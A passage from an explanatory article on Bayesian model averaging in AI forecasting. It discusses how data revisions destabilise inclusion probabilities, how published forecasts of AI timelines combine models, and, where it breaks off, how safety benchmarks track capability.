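
With 88 observations the exponent is 44. If one model's squared error falls by 1.5%, its weight rises by a factor of $0.985^{-44}$, or about 1.94. The exponent grows with the dataset, and so does the effect of the same 1.5%:

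| Observations | Factor by which a 1.5% fall in squared error multiplies a model's weight |
|---|---|
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 88 | 1.94 |
| 211 | 4.9 |
| 809 | about 450 |

The last two rows match the data that Mertens and colleagues used, counted first by base system and then by individual entry. Independent errors partly cancel as $n$ grows, which makes a chance change of 1.5% less likely, but errors that push many systems in the same direction do not.

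In a small dataset, a single AI system can change the model weights a lot. With 40 systems, each contributes 2.5% of the squared error on average, and reducing one model's squared error by that much multiplies its weight by 1.66.

Suppose a revision to the invented data swaps how well compute and release date fit, so that compute alone now explains 81% and release date alone 80%. The models that add post-training effort swap in the same way. Compute's inclusion probability rises from 0.62 to 0.87, and release date's falls from 0.87 to 0.62. The forecast for a halving of compute growth falls from 0.81 to 0.69. It changes less than the inclusion probabilities because the models with both predictors keep nearly half the weight and forecast 0.75 before and after the revision.

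### Three versions of the same growth data

Growth economists encountered this problem when working with revisions of the Penn World Table, the usual source of internationally comparable income figures. Its compilers regularly correct errors, add better national accounts and update prices. In *Determinants of Economic Growth*, Ciccone and Jarocinski (2009) used the 67 candidate variables of Sala-i-Martin and colleagues to explain growth from 1960 to 1996, taking income data from versions 6.0, 6.1 and 6.2 in turn. These versions covered 88, 84 and 79 of the original countries.

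Growth rates in versions 6.1 and 6.2 have a correlation of 93.3%, but the inclusion probabilities differ greatly. Ten variables have an inclusion probability above 50% in at least one of these two versions. Eight of the ten are above 50% in one version and below it in the other, and each of those eight moves by more than 40 percentage points. Some variables also change sharply between 6.0 and 6.2:

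| Variable | Version 6.0 | Version 6.1 | Version 6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of investment goods | 77% | 98% | 2% |
| Share of land in the tropics | 57% | 70% | 5% |
| Fertility in the 1960s | 3% | below 18% | 91% |

Sala-i-Martin and colleagues had also found that malaria in the 1960s was associated with slower growth afterwards, and the economist Jeffrey Sachs used that finding to estimate what malaria costs. With version 6.1 or 6.2, malaria no longer meets their criterion for a robust variable.

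To show the mechanism, Ciccone and Jarocinski restricted the candidate set to the 67 models with exactly one variable. With version 6.1, the number of years a country had been open to trade explains 33% of the variation in growth, more than any other variable, and has an inclusion probability of 84%. The sixth-best variable explains 25% and has an inclusion probability of about 0.6%. With version 6.2, the inclusion probability of trade openness drops to 3%, while that of the East Asia indicator rises from 6% to 97%.

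Even when each variable appears in thousands of models, errors often don't average out, because a few well-fitting models supply most of a variable's probability. When Ciccone and Jarocinski allowed exactly three variables per model, each variable appeared in 2,145 models. A 1% fall in the squared error of the best of those models was associated with a rise of at least 28% in the variable's inclusion probability. Once they accounted for the best-fitting 1% of models, the fit of the more ordinary ones had no statistically significant association with the inclusion probability.

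Adding up inclusion probabilities by theory only partly reduces the instability. Of the seven theory groups with an inclusion probability above 50% in version 6.1 or 6.2, five change by more than 40 percentage points between the two versions. In the full analysis, the group for regional differences stays fairly stable because the indicator for East Asia loses probability in version 6.2 while the one for Africa gains it. For narrower groups of similar measures, three of the four above 50% change by more than 40 points. With a dilution prior, two of five do.

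The revisions changed the list of countries as well as the figures, but the results were also unstable in a simulation that kept the list fixed. Ciccone and Jarocinski added small random errors to the version 6.1 growth rates 30 times, keeping the correlation with the original rates between 97.5% and 98%. In an average run, about two of the seven variables that started above 50% moved by more than 40 percentage points. Close to half of the 67 variables counted as growth determinants in some runs but not in others.

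Ciccone and Jarocinski concluded that international income data are too imprecise for an analysis that starts with no opinion about which variables matter. They suggested using such data only to add evidence on hypotheses that already have support from regional, industry or micro data. In AI forecasting, controlled training experiments could provide that support.

### How much of the instability comes from the method

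Martin Feldkircher and Stefan Zeugner replied in *The impact of data revisions on the robustness of growth determinants* (2012) that much of the instability came from how Ciccone and Jarocinski set up the analysis. One cause was that the list of countries changed between versions of the data. According to Steel, using the same countries throughout roughly halves the changes in inclusion probabilities.

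The other cause was the coefficient prior. Feldkircher and Zeugner replaced the benchmark rule's $g$ of 4,489 with a hyper-g prior, and the instability fell sharply. In the exact formula, a model's fit enters through the factor

$$\left[1+g(1-R^2)\right]^{-(n-1)/2}$$

When $g$ is very large, the 1 inside the bracket hardly matters, and a 1.5% fall in the unexplained share has its full effect on the weight. A small $g$ reduces that effect. For a model with 88 observations and an $R^2$ of 0.90, the fall multiplies the weight by 1.93 at $g=4{,}489$ and by 1.48 at $g=15$. Steel notes that the hyper-g prior is less informative than the fixed one, so the added stability does not come from a stronger prior opinion.

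The prior on the number of predictors mattered less here. Ciccone and Jarocinski repeated their calculations with the beta-binomial prior that Ley and Steel recommend and reached the same conclusions.

A tutorial that accompanies the reply, *Replicating The Impact of Data Revisions on the Robustness of Growth Determinants* (2011), gives a rough idea of the sizes involved. For each variable, Feldkircher and Zeugner divide the highest inclusion probability across the three versions by the lowest, then average this ratio over all the variables:

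| Coefficient prior | Countries differ between versions | Same 79 countries throughout |
|---|---|---|
| $g=K^2$ | 43.0 | 18.7 |
| $g=n$ | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Hyper-g | 3.7 | 5.2 |

The tutorial used only 5,000 draws from the space of models, compared with 80 million in the paper, so only the large differences in the table mean much. The ratio also gives a lot of weight to unimportant variables, since a move from 0.1% to 4.3% counts as a 43-fold change. The hyper-g prior lowers the ratio partly by raising the smallest probabilities. In the tutorial, most variables have inclusion probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.6 under the hyper-g prior, whereas the fixed prior puts most of them near zero. The hyper-g results are more stable but less decisive, which Steel considers a reasonable response to data of relatively low quality.

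Some instability remains even then. In *Measuring Income with Penn World Table Data*, Crespo Cuaresma, Feldkircher and colleagues (2015) attribute a significant amount of the variation to the data revisions themselves.

Another remedy is to restrict which models are averaged. Rockey and Temple, in *Growth econometrics for agnostics and true believers*, required every model to include a country's initial income and indicators for its region. Steel reports that this made the results more robust, even with later versions of the income data. An AI forecaster could similarly require every model to include compute and release date. In the worked example, this would keep the forecast at 0.75 however the data were revised, but only by excluding the models in which a compute slowdown has no effect or its full effect.

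Doppelhofer, Hansen and Weeks (2016), in *Determinants of long-term economic growth redux*, treated each country's true income as unknown and eight versions of the Penn World Table as noisy measurements of it. They estimated the true incomes and averaged over growth models at the same time, and 18 variables remained robust. Forecasters could use the same approach for AI, treating several rounds of testing as noisy measurements of a system's capability.

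### A revision to METR's time horizons

The time horizons that an AI forecaster might use as the outcome are themselves estimates from a fitted curve. For each AI system, METR relates the chance of success on a task to the time $t$ that the task takes a skilled human:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-b(\log h-\log t)}}$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon at 50% reliability, and $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at 80% reliability is $h\,(1/4)^{1/b}$, which is further below $h$ when the curve is shallower.

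METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revision much like those to the Penn World Table. METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, raised the number that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and moved its tests to different software. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. In annual terms, time horizons had been growing 4.6-fold a year on the old data and 6.9-fold on the new. The trend became steeper because the estimates for older systems fell and those for newer ones rose:

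| AI system | Version 1.0, minutes | Version 1.1, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Version 1.1 covers only 14 of the 33 systems in version 1.0, so the change in sample could also have altered the trend, as it did in the growth data. METR lists both old and new values for seven systems released since 2023. Fitting straight lines to those seven gives doubling times of about 174 days with the old values and 138 with the new. The trend shortens by nearly the same proportion when the systems are held fixed, so the change in sample explains little of the difference. METR attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and to random variation between test runs, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different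 mix of difficulty.

Most of the new estimates fall within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals are wide. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate in version 1.0 and is still 2.3 times in version 1.1. METR has measured human completion times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

METR calculates each system's interval separately, so the intervals also don't show how errors are correlated across systems, which matters for comparing models. The systems attempt largely the same tasks, so a change of tasks can shift many of their estimates together. Independent errors would rarely lower both of the old GPT-4 estimates and raise all five of the newer ones. Such a revision may not move much weight between compute and release date, since both rise over time, but it could still raise the forecast of every model that contains either one.

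### How assumptions change a time horizon

In March 2026, METR examined how its own modelling assumptions affect the estimates. It had just removed a penalty term that had made the fitted curves too shallow, a correction that cut the 50% time horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. The note looks for other choices that could matter as much:

| Choice | 50% time horizon of recent systems | 80% time horizon of recent systems |
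|---|---|---|
| Different selection of tasks | Often a factor of two in either direction | Not given separately |
| Different curve relating success to task length | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Private tasks only | Usually similar, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 | Usually lower |
| Allowing for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, with 0–60% possible | Perhaps 20% higher, with 0–50% possible |

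Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest time horizon when METR wrote the note, and its estimate is the most sensitive. No task in the set takes longer than 30 hours, so there is little data on where its success rate drops. In one test, METR changed the record so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This is strictly better performance, but the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon but almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

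Leaving out the public tasks reduced METR's estimate of Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, a difference of about three months of progress if the horizon doubles every 131 days. Most of the drop came from five research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did especially well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

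METR also tested how well different curves predicted groups of tasks left out of the fit. The best curve used the same steepness $b$ for every AI system. The standard method estimates $b$ separately for each system, and this extra flexibility made the predictions slightly worse.

METR concluded that most reasonable alternatives stay within the existing confidence intervals and that the selection of tasks is a larger source of uncertainty. This is more reassuring about individual estimates than about the trend, because most of the alternatives lower the 50% horizons of the newest systems and change older ones less. They would therefore flatten the end of the curve, which the version 1.1 revision had made steeper. A forecaster judging whether progress is speeding up relies on these last few points.

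### Four curves through the same points

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzes the data to see how much they reveal about the shape of the trend. Its statistical model comes from educational testing, where analysts estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. Here AI systems replace the students and tasks replace the questions. Ability follows one of four curves over time. The linear curve means a constant doubling time, estimated at 4.3 months, and the quadratic curve means accelerating growth. The power law can bend either way, and the saturating curve levels off.

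| Trend in ability | Mean date for a one-month horizon | Mean date for a 125-year horizon | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Saturating | Almost never reached | Almost never reached | None |

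For the 125-year horizon, the linear and quadratic trends each give a mean date outside the other's 95% interval. If a forecaster weighted the two trends equally, nearly three quarters of the variance in the date would come from the choice between them.

The four curves differ by at most about six points on a score that estimates how well each would predict observations left out of the fit. Whether that gap is small depends on the weighting scheme. Some averaging methods use the exponential of this score as a weight, so a gap of six would mean odds of about 400 to 1. A forecaster should check the gap against its standard error before using such odds. The reanalysis treats the choice of shape as mostly a matter of priors. It also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and the posterior for that date stayed close to the prior.

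Averaging over predictors alone leaves out uncertainty about the shape of each predictor's effect. If release date enters every model as a straight line, any weighted average of those models is also a straight line in release date, so acceleration has a probability of zero. The forecaster has to add models with other shapes to the candidate set, which can change the priors. With three predictors, four of the eight models contain release date. Giving each of those four models three possible shapes makes 16 models, 12 of which contain release date. If all 16 are equally likely beforehand, the prior inclusion probability of release date rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Dividing each original model's prior among its shapes keeps it at 0.5.

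If the models include a saturating curve that may never reach the milestone, the average waiting time has no finite value, but the forecaster can still report the probability of reaching the milestone by a given year.

In the comments, a METR staff member pointed out that METR has data back to 2019 and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. The reanalysis then added a fit to all the data. The scores were even closer, within about three points, although the older systems introduce a bend that a single smooth curve doesn't fit well.

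The other main dispute was over METR's horizons at 80% reliability, which the reanalysis argued are about ten times too long because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the average success rate. METR staff answered that their curve already reflects this variation, since they fit it to every attempt at tasks of each length. For a system that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while the reanalysis gave about 110 minutes for a task of typical difficulty and 5 minutes for one picked at random. The reanalysis's author conceded that METR's figure does not describe a typical task but doubted that it describes a random one.

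A statistician who works with METR built a separate Bayesian version that also averages over random tasks, and its 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice METR's. The reanalysis used much the same data but differed from this version by a factor of about 20 on the 80% horizon. The statistician guessed that the reanalysis had counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. The choice between typical and random tasks has a smaller effect on distant dates. Switching from typical to random tasks delays the 80% date for a 125-year horizon by 10 to 20 months, depending on the curve, while switching from the quadratic to the linear trend delays it by almost three years.

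### Checks to run

A forecaster should refit the whole candidate set on each version of the data, first with only the AI systems that all the versions share and then with every system. The difference between the two sets of results shows how much the changing sample matters. $g$ should stay the same across runs, because a default that depends on the number of observations would change the prior along with the data. Another run with a hyper-g prior shows whether a large fixed $g$ is exaggerating small differences in fit.

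The next check is to drop one system at a time. Doppelhofer and colleagues found that the importance of mining as a growth determinant depended almost entirely on one country, Botswana. Ciccone and Jarocinski also cite an experiment by Ley and Steel, who dropped a random 15% of the observations and found that some inclusion probabilities varied between zero and near certainty. In the worked example, if one AI system accounts for 10% of the release-date model's squared error but only 4% of the compute model's, leaving it out raises the odds in favour of release date from 2.8 to 1 to nearly 10 to 1. With 40 systems and eight models, the check takes 320 small regressions. Systems from the same family can share an error, so it is worth dropping whole families too.

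A forecaster can simulate errors in the data to account for revisions that have not happened yet. For time horizons, the forecaster should resample the tasks and re-estimate every system from the same resampled set, which preserves the errors that the systems share. Drawing each system's horizon separately from its published interval would lose these shared errors.

The published result should give separate ranges for the inclusion probabilities and the forecast, because one can be much more stable than the other. If the swap described earlier were the only revision to the worked example, the range would be 0.62 to 0.87 for compute's inclusion probability and 0.69 to 0.81 for the growth forecast. The published result should also name the system whose removal changes the forecast most, so that readers know which measurement to check first.

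## How published AI forecasts combine models

Forecasters rarely rely on a single model of AI progress, but none seems to have published a full Bayesian average. Some pool the best-fitting equations, some weight whole forecasting methods by judgement, and some average other people's forecasts. In Bayesian model averaging, a model's weight starts as a prior probability, and a fixed rule then updates it on the data. The forecasters' approaches set weights in other ways, and in some of them new data do not directly change the weights.

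### Pooling the ten best specifications

The often-cited estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months or so comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). It is now mainly of historical interest, since the data end in 2023 and leave out post-training. Ho and colleagues gathered about 231 language systems with known size, training data and publication date, and modelled each system's error at predicting standard collections of text:

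$$L = A\,N^{-\alpha}e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + B\,D^{-\beta}e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $L$ is the prediction error, $N$ the number of parameters in the network, $D$ the amount of training text, and $Y$ the publication year, counted from a reference year $Y_0$. The other letters are constants to estimate. The two exponential terms represent algorithmic progress, because they lower the error each year even if $N$ and $D$ stay the same.

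Ho and colleagues wrote 15 versions of this equation. Some let algorithms improve only the use of parameters or only the use of data. Others gave each text collection its own constants, or let the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change over time. They fitted each version with six strengths of a penalty that shrinks the estimates, for a total of 90 specifications. To score a specification, they left out one system, fitted the equation to the rest, predicted the missing system, and repeated this for every system.

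The best equation with algorithmic progress has a mean squared error of 0.0485, clearly lower than the 0.0631 of the best equation without it. The leading equations are nearly tied, however, and Ho and colleagues preferred one that scored 0.0486 because it has two fewer parameters than the top one and gives a single rate of progress for all the text collections.

| Estimate | Median time for efficiency to double | 95% interval |
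|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months |
| Top ten pooled | 7.8 months | 1.5 to 17.6 months |

Pooling the equations barely changes the median but makes the interval about 64% wider. Part of the extra width comes from disagreement between equations, which forecasters omit when they report only their preferred one. Some may also come from equations with noisier estimates. The fast end of the pooled interval is hard to believe, since doubling every 1.5 months means a 256-fold gain each year. An explicit prior on the rate of progress would have given such values little weight.

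Ho and colleagues pool the estimates from the top ten, which gives each of the ten a weight of about one tenth and everything else zero. The cut-off is fairly arbitrary. If each combination of equation and penalty counts as a model, as in their appendix, two specifications tie for tenth place and two more score within about 0.1% of them. The ten also come from only five of the 15 equations, so an equation that does well with several penalties gets several shares of the weight. BMA would require a prior that specifies how much weight such near-copies should have together.

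Weights based on fit would have been less even. With about 200 systems and normally distributed errors, the scores imply odds of roughly 4 to 1 for the best specification over the tenth, and hundreds of billions to one over the best equation without algorithmic progress. These odds are only a rough guide because they treat the cross-validation errors like the squared errors in the BIC-type weight. New data can change the pooled estimate by changing each equation's fit, but they change the weights only when a specification enters or leaves the top ten, so a tiny change in score can remove a specification entirely.

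### Three anchors for one milestone

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, combines whole forecasting methods. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system so useful that the leading developer would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group forecasts when this system will arrive with a simulation of effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The simulation also accounts for changes in compute growth and for AI systems that speed up AI research.

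An anchor is the evidence used to estimate how much effective compute the milestone requires. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the only anchor was METR's time horizon, and revenue counted only informally. The August 2026 update by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, uses three anchors:

| Anchor | Trend to extrapolate | What the forecaster has to guess |
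|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Length of coding tasks that AI systems complete | The time horizon of an Automated Coder, and how far growth will speed up |
| Coding uplift | How much faster engineers at AI companies work with AI | The true uplift today, how fast it is growing, and, in the simple version, the uplift at the milestone |
| Revenue | Annual revenue of the leading developer | The revenue at the milestone, and how far revenue growth will slow |

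The uplift method has a simple version. If $U$ is today's uplift, $U^*$ the uplift at the milestone and $T$ the time in which $U-1$ doubles, the wait is

$$T\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{U^*-1}{U-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's median guesses are $U=2$, $U^*=20$ and $T=5$ months, which give about 21 months, or May 2028. The evidence for $U$ is weak. One METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. With the other two guesses unchanged, the milestone is 44 months away at an uplift of 1.04 and 13 months away at an uplift of 4.

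Each author chooses their own weights for the three anchors, and the simulation mixes the resulting forecasts. Uplift gets the most weight because its value at the milestone is clearer and its trend looks closer to exponential. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift and reflect coding ability more directly than revenue does. These reasons are sensible, but none of them concerns how accurate each method's past predictions have been.

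New data affect the forecast mostly through the authors' guesses about parameters, and no formula lowers a method's weight when it makes errors. The authors can revise the weights, and they often change their forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An earlier redesign of the simulation had moved the group's median later by roughly three to five years, more than that period's new evidence had.

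The authors also adjust the result after mixing. Their August forecasts, which assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, were:

| Author | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland moved the date later to allow for undiscovered errors in the simulation and for shortages of training data. Moving the date later had helped before. An older version gave a median of December 2028 for a similar milestone, while Lifland said 2030, which he thinks now looks more accurate. Halstead lowered the probability that an Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Both adjustments leave some probability for models nobody has written down.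 Kokotajlo moved the date one month earlier and became slightly more confident, partly because the three methods agreed.

### Did the methods agree independently?

Kokotajlo wrote that the three methods "gave basically the same answer, independently", and explained that the parameters were guessed before the dates were calculated. This is a reasonable precaution against choosing parameters to get a preferred date. But the methods share a simulation, and in each author's forecast the same person made the guesses for all three.

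The shared simulation matters most. Suppose each anchor says how far away the milestone is at today's rate of progress, and the simulation says how much faster or slower progress will become. If $S_i$ is the distance for anchor $i$ in months and $a$ is the average future speed relative to today, the wait is roughly

$$t_i = \frac{S_i}{a}$$

If the distances are 20, 22 and 24 months, the forecasts are the same as the distances with $a=1$, and about 13, 15 and 16 months with $a=1.5$. The anchors agree closely in both cases, so their agreement is no evidence about $a$.

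The models can also share the influence of the person who chooses their parameters. Someone who already expects an Automated Coder around 2028 may find parameter values reasonable when they point to that date, even without calculating it. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have done this unconsciously. They tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift method first. Their forecasts are also not independent of one another, because Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months partly in deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

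A short calculation shows how much this dependence matters. If three estimates have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and each pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+2\rho)}{3}$$

Averaging the three anchors gives a standard deviation 42% smaller than that of one estimate if their errors are independent, but only 7% smaller if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Nobody has measured this correlation, but the shared simulation alone suggests it is well above zero.

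Mixing forecasts does not produce this gain in precision. If three methods give identical probability distributions, their mixture is the same distribution, even if the methods are independent. The same is true of BMA, which assumes that one of the models is right. Kokotajlo's extra confidence was therefore a separate judgement, and how much was justified depends on how correlated the methods are.

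Kokotajlo also cited a fourth method, which compares real progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75%. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The comparison tests the scenario against events, but Lifland and Kokotajlo helped write that scenario, and AI uplift is one of the measures they grade. Counting this as a fourth independent estimate would give extra weight to some of the same evidence and assumptions.

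### The November revision

Within three months, the group's forecasts changed sharply. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts these estimates into a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI. Even Kokotajlo's August simulation, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4%.

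The surprise was about the pace of progress. All three anchors take that pace from the shared simulation, so their agreement in August offered little protection against this error.

In the November update, all the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027, if nobody substantially slows development. This is an AI system that would let a company replace all its human researchers, so it is a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at 50%. The new forecasts use several methods:

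| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Linear trend in AI systems' skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential trend in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in research uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Simple feedback model by the researcher Tom Davidson, if software alone can sustain the acceleration | 2027 |
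| Simulation filtered to match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The filtered simulation is the closest of these to Bayesian updating. Lifland and colleagues kept the old parameter distributions and selected the simulated histories that matched the new estimate. In effect, this gives weight to the parameter settings that predicted the estimate and removes the others. Fewer than 4% of the histories in Kokotajlo's simulation reached a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. Adding a second condition, a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, makes the forecast later, because progress then appears to be speeding up less quickly.

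Filtering only changes the weight of parameter settings, so it cannot correct an equation that is wrong at every setting. Lifland and colleagues checked separately for such faults and reached no firm conclusion. The filter also depends on an uncertain measurement. METR would not be surprised by a true overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A Bayesian analysis would include this measurement error and give partial weight to histories near 1.7.

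The November methods overlap as well. The first row of the table is a simplified version of the simulation, and the automation figures come from Anthropic itself. Outside the group, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the same METR report and shows that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with the modelling and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. An analyst who treated this forecast and the November update as separate evidence would count METR's estimate twice.

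Other readers of the report changed their views less. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and argues that many forecasters should have made much of this update months earlier. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) questions the simulation's assumption that the step from automated AI research to AI systems that outperform experts in nearly every field is one more research milestone. People with later forecasts often argue that this step needs data from outside AI research, which could take much longer to collect.

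Tadepalli points out that METR's evidence does not help settle this dispute. A model with the bottleneck and a model without it can assign the same probability to faster research at Anthropic. If they do, the Bayes factor between them is one, and the evidence should not shift weight toward the model without the bottleneck. Faster AI research can still bring the final date forward in both models.

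### Averaging other people's forecasts

Epoch AI reviewed ten forecasts of transformative AI or artificial general intelligence, most of them from 2022 or earlier. Eight staff members assigned weights to the five forecasts from explicit models and, separately, to the five based on judgement. For each model, they estimated how likely its assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. Epoch AI then scaled the weights to sum to one and averaged them across the staff.

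| Model | Basis of the forecast | Average weight | Range across staff | Probability by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Compute used by brains and evolution | 0.50 | 0.14–0.83 | 47% |
| Semi-informative priors | Past research as a series of failed trials | 0.28 | 0.08–0.50 | 11% |
| Phase transitions | Past jumps in economic growth | 0.16 | 0.04–0.29 | 8% |
| Insights | Number of discoveries still needed | 0.03 | 0–0.15 | 8% |
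| Whole brain emulation | Time needed to simulate a human brain | 0.03 | 0–0.07 | 25% |

Epoch AI combined the models with the BMA formula, but used staff opinions as weights instead of posterior probabilities. The probability of transformative AI by 2050 is about 29% with the average weights. It ranges from about 16% to 41% with individual staff members' weights, a large spread for colleagues who read the same forecasts.

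For the judgement-based forecasts, Epoch AI used the geometric mean of odds, which averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back into a probability. It treated these forecasts as sources of information to combine, not as competing sets of assumptions, because it reasoned that the forecasters had already considered many models. Epoch AI warns that the choice of averaging rule can matter even more than the weights. The difference is modest for the five models in 2050, where the geometric mean of odds would give about 24% instead of 29%.

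Experience could not change the model weights much, because most of these models predict only a distant event. Biological anchors gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, and phase transitions gave 3%. If 2030 passed without it, an outcome the two models had given 92% and 97%, the odds between them would shift by only 5%. Intermediate predictions are more useful, and the staff took some into account. They gave whole brain emulation little weight partly because its projections of compute had turned out wrong.

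The two lists also overlap. Ajeya Cotra wrote the biological anchors report, and Cotra's personal forecast, which has a weight of 0.17 in the second list, comes from an updated version of the same model. Staff who trusted the model tended to trust the personal forecast too. Holden Karnofsky's forecast, also in the second list, draws on several of the models in the first. Keeping the lists apart avoids counting these forecasts twice in one average, but because of the overlap, similar results from the two lists are only weak confirmation.

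Larger comparisons can also treat related forecasts as independent. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates, and they consider the signal stronger because the methods are independent. They also say that the field relies on a narrow set of methods. People who answer surveys or bet on markets can read the compute-based models, and everyone sees the same new AI systems. The shared shift may well be the right response to that evidence, but the methods do not confirm it independently.

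### When judgement has to set the weights

Judged weights have an advantage over BMA when the models share no common dataset. BMA cannot weigh a model of revenue against a model of time horizons on their usual data, because the two predict different outcomes. Sarma and colleagues also note that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration. Forecasters who judge the weights can use knowledge that no dataset contains, such as a reason to expect revenue growth to slow or the fact that nobody knows which time horizon would be enough to automate coding. BMA also requires judgement to set its priors.

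The disadvantage of setting weights by judgment is that they do not fall automatically when a method predicts badly. Supporters can revise a parameter after each surprise and leave the method's weight unchanged. Related methods also gain influence when there are many of them, as a theory with many proxies can in BMA.

A forecaster can keep the judged weights as a prior and update them using predictions that every method can make. For example, each version of the AI Futures simulation could give a probability distribution for next quarter's capability index. When the result came in, the forecaster would update the weights with Bayes' theorem. If two methods started with equal weights, and one had given a 4% chance to what happened while the other had given 20%, their new weights would be 17% and 83%. A single quarter can mislead, and a method that predicts the next quarter well may not predict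 the next decade well, so the forecaster might update by less than the theorem implies. Publishing the weights before each result would let readers see how much the evidence had changed them.

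## Forecasting safety outcomes instead of capabilities

Forecasters can use BMA to predict safety outcomes as well as capabilities, such as how often AI systems will make up answers, how strongly they will tailor their outputs to whatever scores them, how well they will resist misuse, or how many incidents people will report. The formulas stay the same, but the candidate predictors change. Reasonable candidates include general capability, the amount of reinforcement learning (training that rewards outputs a grader scores highly), the type of alignment training, the developer and the scale of deployment.

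Deployment scale matters most for incidents, because a widely used system has more chances to fail. If one system gets 100 times as much use as another and has ten times as many reported incidents, its rate per use is a tenth as high. An incident regression should therefore predict the rate per use, though that rate can still mislead if journalists and researchers watch popular systems more closely.

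### How far safety scores follow capability

General capability is the main confounder. It tends to rise along with the other predictors, and it can change a safety score directly. Suppose newer systems have had more reinforcement learning and are also more capable. If understanding a complicated situation helps on a safety test, these systems will score better. In a regression that omits capability, the improvement will look like an effect of reinforcement learning.

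Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety benchmarks track capability in an earlier generation of AI systems. They combined 26 chat systems' scores on 12 capability benchmarks into a single number, weighted to capture as much of the variation between systems as possible. It captured 71%. They then correlated the systems' ranking on this number with their ranking on each safety benchmark, and many of the correlations were high. They were 0.79 for MT-Bench and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, two tests of whether people or AI judges prefer a system's answers. Capability benchmarks correlate with one another at about 0.68 on average, so these two "alignment" tests were hardly distinct from capability tests.

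Newer measurements are much less uniform. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 systems from 2024 and 2025 on several safety benchmarks and two tests of academic knowledge, then added newer systems for some outcomes. *ELBench* (2026) compared nine systems meant for or used in education.

| Safety outcome (higher is safer) | Study | AI systems | Correlation with capability |
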